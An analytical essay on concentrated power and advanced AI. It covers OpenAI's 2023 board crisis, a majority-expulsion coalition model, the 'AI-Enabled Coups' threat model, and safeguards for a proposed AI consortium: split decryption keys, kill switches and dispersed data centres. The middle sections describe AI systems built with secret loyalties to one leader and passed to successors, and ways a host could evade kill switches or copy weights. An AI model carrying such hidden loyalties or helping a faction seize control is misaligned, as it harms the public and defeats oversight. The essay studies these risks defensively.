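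OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

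The review has two weaknesses as evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, also reports that the review never produced a written report, so outsiders have only the company's summary. The finding about safety is narrower than it may sound, because a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it can't oversee safety either. McCauley said the directors were worried about their oversight when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

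WilmerHale also found that the board acted in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond. The directors did not expect their decision to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he kept his document from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also said much of his evidence came from Murati and that he did not check it with the other people it named.

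Secrecy probably made the vote possible, since a warning would have given Altman time to organise. But employees and investors then first heard of the dispute through a short announcement that gave no evidence. A board that needs secrecy before a vote could still test its evidence privately, prepare an explanation to publish the same day, and consider how each group it depends on will respond.

### When a majority can expel the rest

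OpenAI's directors could expel each other by majority vote, as the members of many groups can. This raises the question of why majorities do not keep expelling people until one person is left. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin gave an answer in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Their model works as follows:

1. Each member has a fixed amount of power, which could come from votes, money or weapons.
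2. Any set of members with more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who lose everything and cannot return.
3. The survivors can then expel some of their own number in the same way. Nobody can make a binding promise not to.
4. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power.

Suppose A has 5 units of power, B has 4 and C has 3. Any two of them could expel the third and would then have more to share. But if B and C expelled A, B could then expel C, because B's 4 units would be more than half of the remaining 7. C should therefore refuse to join B. The weaker member of every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay.

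If D joins with 6 units, A, B and C have 12 of the 18 units and can expel D. They can do so safely, because none of the three could then expel another. Expelling D raises A's share of the prize from 28% to 42%, B's from 22% to 33% and C's from 17% to 25%. They expel the strongest member because removing D leaves the most for the others.

When members are nearly equal in power, the model predicts that a group under majority rule is stable only if it has 1, 3, 7, 15 or, in general, 2ᵐ − 1 members. Nearly equal here means that a larger set of members always has more power than a smaller one, and no two sets have exactly the same power. To see why, suppose that groups of k members are stable. In a larger group of up to 2k members, the k strongest have more than half the power and can safely expel everyone else. In a group of 2k + 1, any k members have just under half the power, and any larger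 majority would itself break up later, so nobody tries to expel anyone.

| Number of nearly equal members | What happens under majority rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | the stronger expels the weaker |
| 3 | all stay |
| 4, 5 or 6 | three stay and the rest go |
| 7 | all stay |
| 8 to 14 | seven stay and the rest go |

If expulsion instead takes two-thirds of the power, the same reasoning shows that the stable sizes become 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. Nine nearly equal states would then be unstable, because seven of them could safely expel the other two. Forethought's draft treaty for a consortium does not list expulsion among its major decisions, but members with two-thirds of the votes can amend the treaty, and they could use an amendment to expel another member.

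These exact sizes are fragile. If two members have exactly equal power, neither can expel the other, so two becomes a stable size. The stable sizes under majority rule are then 1, 2, 4 and 8, and seven is no longer among them. Anthropic's seven founders have one vote each. If they could expel each other by majority vote, and if votes were their only source of power, four of them could safely remove the other three. If their influence also differed slightly, the model would predict that all seven stay. (In practice, a majority might have to force a founder out of the company first.)

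A more robust lesson is that a departure can endanger the members who remain. If one of seven nearly equal members resigns, three of the remaining six can expel the other three. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it became feasible only after several directors had left and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly to Altman. A group can reduce this risk by filling vacancies quickly or by requiring every member except the accused to agree to an expulsion.

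OpenAI's case also shows where the model's assumptions fail. Altman kept his power after losing his seat because the staff were willing to follow him. The prize was not fixed either, since expelling him could have destroyed most of the company's value. In the model, members care only about their own share, but a director who thinks a colleague is dangerous may vote to expel that colleague even at the risk of being expelled next. Courts can also enforce some promises between members of a company, although they may be unable to do so between states.

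### When a faction no longer needs other people

A faction that seizes control usually needs many people to cooperate, including engineers to keep the system running, officials to carry out orders and soldiers willing to use force. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, for example, the troops who were supposed to storm the Russian parliament never did, and the coup collapsed.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this restraint. They focus on company leaders, heads of state and military officials, and describe three ways a small group could gain the advantage.

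The simplest way for a leader to override the group's decision is to replace people with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. Human workers can refuse an illegal order, leak it to a journalist or go on strike, but a system trained to follow its leaders' instructions might do none of these. A leader could also have developers build secret loyalty to him or her into systems that appear to serve everyone. If those systems helped to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A few people might also have exclusive access to the most capable system and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy before anyone else had a comparable one.

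In 2023, the threat by 747 OpenAI employees to resign mattered because the company needed them. If AI systems could have done their work, whoever controlled the systems could have accepted the resignations. Forethought's note on world government describes a similar danger, in which the chief executive of a company that had built AGI might start ignoring the board.

The expulsion model helps show why other members might fail to prevent this. Suppose again that A, B and C have 5, 4 and 3 units of power, but A will soon gain sole access to an AI system worth another 3. A would then have 8 units to the others' 7 and could expel both. B and C could act first and expel A, but B could then expel C, so C loses either way. The fear of being expelled next, which kept the three together, now discourages B and C from defending themselves. They would need a way to commit to staying together after expelling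 A, such as a treaty that an outside power would enforce.

There are several objections to this argument. Until robots could do these jobs, a faction would still need people to supply electricity to the buildings that house its AI chips, and to repair and guard them. A company would also have to deal with its government, which has an army. Rivals with similar AI systems could use them to detect and resist an attempted coup, so the danger is greatest if one project gets far ahead. Davidson and colleagues reason mainly from scenarios and past coups, which can show that something is possible but not how likely it is.

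Another objection is that a refusal by the staff is not always good. OpenAI's employees overruled directors whose job was to supervise the chief executive. With a loyal AI workforce, the board might have made its decision hold. AI would strengthen whoever controls it, which in principle could be a safety committee as easily as a reckless chief executive. But the people who run a company day to day are probably better placed than part-time directors to control its AI systems.

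Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and that several parties have access to the most powerful capabilities. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the AI's rules should likewise prevent it from being loyal to any one person or country. These measures rely on the system to refuse where an employee might have. They work only if developers can train such refusals reliably, and if no single member can later remove them by retraining the system.

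### Splitting the key to the weights

MacAskill's other safeguards rely less on the system's behaviour. One would require six of the consortium's nine founding members to agree before anyone could decrypt the model's weights, though he would adopt this rule only "if technically feasible".

The mathematics is the easiest part. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published threshold secret sharing, a method that splits a secret so that a chosen number of people can reconstruct it but any smaller number learn nothing about it. Suppose A, B and C want any two of them to be able to recover the number 7. They pick a random slope, such as 4, and draw the line y = 7 + 4x. The secret is the height of the line where x is 0, and each member receives a different point elsewhere on the line.

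| Member | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 19 |

If B and C combine their points, they can work out that the line rises by 4 at each step. They then go back two steps from B's point to get 15 − 8 = 7. B alone cannot do this, because a line through one point can start at any height. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single point reveals nothing about the secret.) To require six members out of nine, the group uses a curve that takes six points to determine. The secret would be the key that decrypts the weights, which is far smaller than the weights.

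This would make stored weights much harder to steal. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of stealing each founder's share, the chance of getting at least six of the nine would be about 0.006%. If each founder had a 10% chance of losing its share, the chance of the founders losing so many that they locked themselves out would be higher, at about 0.8%. In practice the thefts or losses would not be independent, since all nine founders might buy the same flawed storage device.

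The arrangement also distributes power differently from the consortium's votes. The United States could block any major decision, but any six founders could decrypt the weights, and 28 of the 84 possible sets of six do not include the United States. If the other eight founders had equal shares, six of them would hold about 11% of the equity. The group could prevent this by encrypting the weights twice, once with the shared key and once with a key held by the United States. Each of the other eight would still have less power than the United States, but any four founders could keep the weights locked.

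A harder problem is that a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Once six founders have unlocked them, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them, and nobody can tell from the shares that a copy exists. Some chips can decrypt data in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to read. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly broken such protections, and the host country's government would have that access. Cryptographers can also compute on the separate shares without combining them, but this is still far too slow for the largest models.

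A country that cannot copy the weights could train a new model instead. The draft treaty forbids members to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the consortium's approval, but a country that was ready to seize a data centre would presumably ignore that rule too. Splitting the key would at least delay it.

People already use secret sharing for important keys. The organisation that maintains the internet's directory of names has given seven people around the world parts of a backup key, and any five of them can recover it together. They rarely need to, but a consortium would need its weights every day. No group of states is known to have protected a leading AI model in this way.

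### Kill switches and scattered data centres

A kill switch applies while the weights are in use. In MacAskill's proposal, if the United States took over a data centre, the other founders could use their switches to stop the machines without sending troops.

Apart from the false alarms that come with letting one member act alone, the switch's main weakness is that it has to work in a building someone else controls. A host government could cut the cable that carries the signal or rewire the power supply before defying the group. A safer design would have the chips stop unless they regularly received fresh permission from the members. Cutting the cable would then stop the chips, although an accidental break would do the same. The host might still find a way to alter the chips, but this would take longer and inspectors could look for signs of it.

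A kill switch also can't recall weights that someone has already copied, and it is useful only if the members notice the takeover in time. Even then, they may hesitate if their own hospitals and armed forces rely on the system, because shutting it down would hurt them as well. The country that seized it might count on their hesitation.

Spreading the data centres over several countries limits how much one government can seize. Half of the consortium's computing power would be in the United States. The draft treaty puts the rest in "a Founding Member country or countries", which would allow the other half to be in a single country and, read literally, that country could be the United States. The members would have to change this wording if they wanted real protection.

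Even with the best wording, a seizure might succeed with only half of the world's most powerful AI project. The United States could still run the system on its half, with fewer copies or at a lower speed. The founders that supply chips and chip-making machines could refuse to send more, but this would have little effect until the existing chips wore out or fell behind. Scattering the data centres also gives spies more sites to attack. Scattering probably helps most when combined with kill switches, because the other founders could then shut down the American half and keep using their own.

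Shared control of dangerous technology on one country's territory has a precedent. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that needed both a British and an American officer to launch. But that arrangement prevented a launch, which neither country wanted in peacetime, while a kill switch has to interrupt a system that runs all day. Companies already operate data centres in many countries and can turn them off, but each company controls its own. No data centre for advanced AI is publicly known to have a kill switch controlled by several foreign governments.

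### Terms that expire

Members may be more willing to accept a decision if they know it is temporary. The draft treaty is therefore interim and could last for up to five years after AGI. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. An expiry date also lowers the stakes of the first negotiation, because a state that accepts a small share of the votes does so only for a limited time.

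Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill based his proposal, shows that this can work. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones that took effect in 1973. These capped any member's votes at 40%, although the United States had begun with about 60%. But the United States could not use communications satellites to disarm the other members, and it had good reasons to keep its allies in the system.

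If AGI progress is very fast, the member with the most control over the system might stop needing the others before the five years are up. The others could then put little trust in its promise to renegotiate, for the same reason that Sutskever and Brockman distrusted Musk's promise in 2017 that his control of OpenAI would be temporary. The members could instead renegotiate earlier, while the weaker ones can still refuse to cooperate, for example when the system first automates a fixed share of the project's own research. They would know less then about what they were dividing, but they could agree on a series of short terms instead of one long one.

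The treaty also needs a default for when the terms expire. Continuing the old shares would favour the United States. If the weights instead stayed locked until six founders accepted new terms, the United States would have a reason to negotiate, but any four founders would have a reason to hold out for more. The members could ease this problem by letting the system continue its existing work during negotiations, but banning the training of a more powerful one until they agreed.
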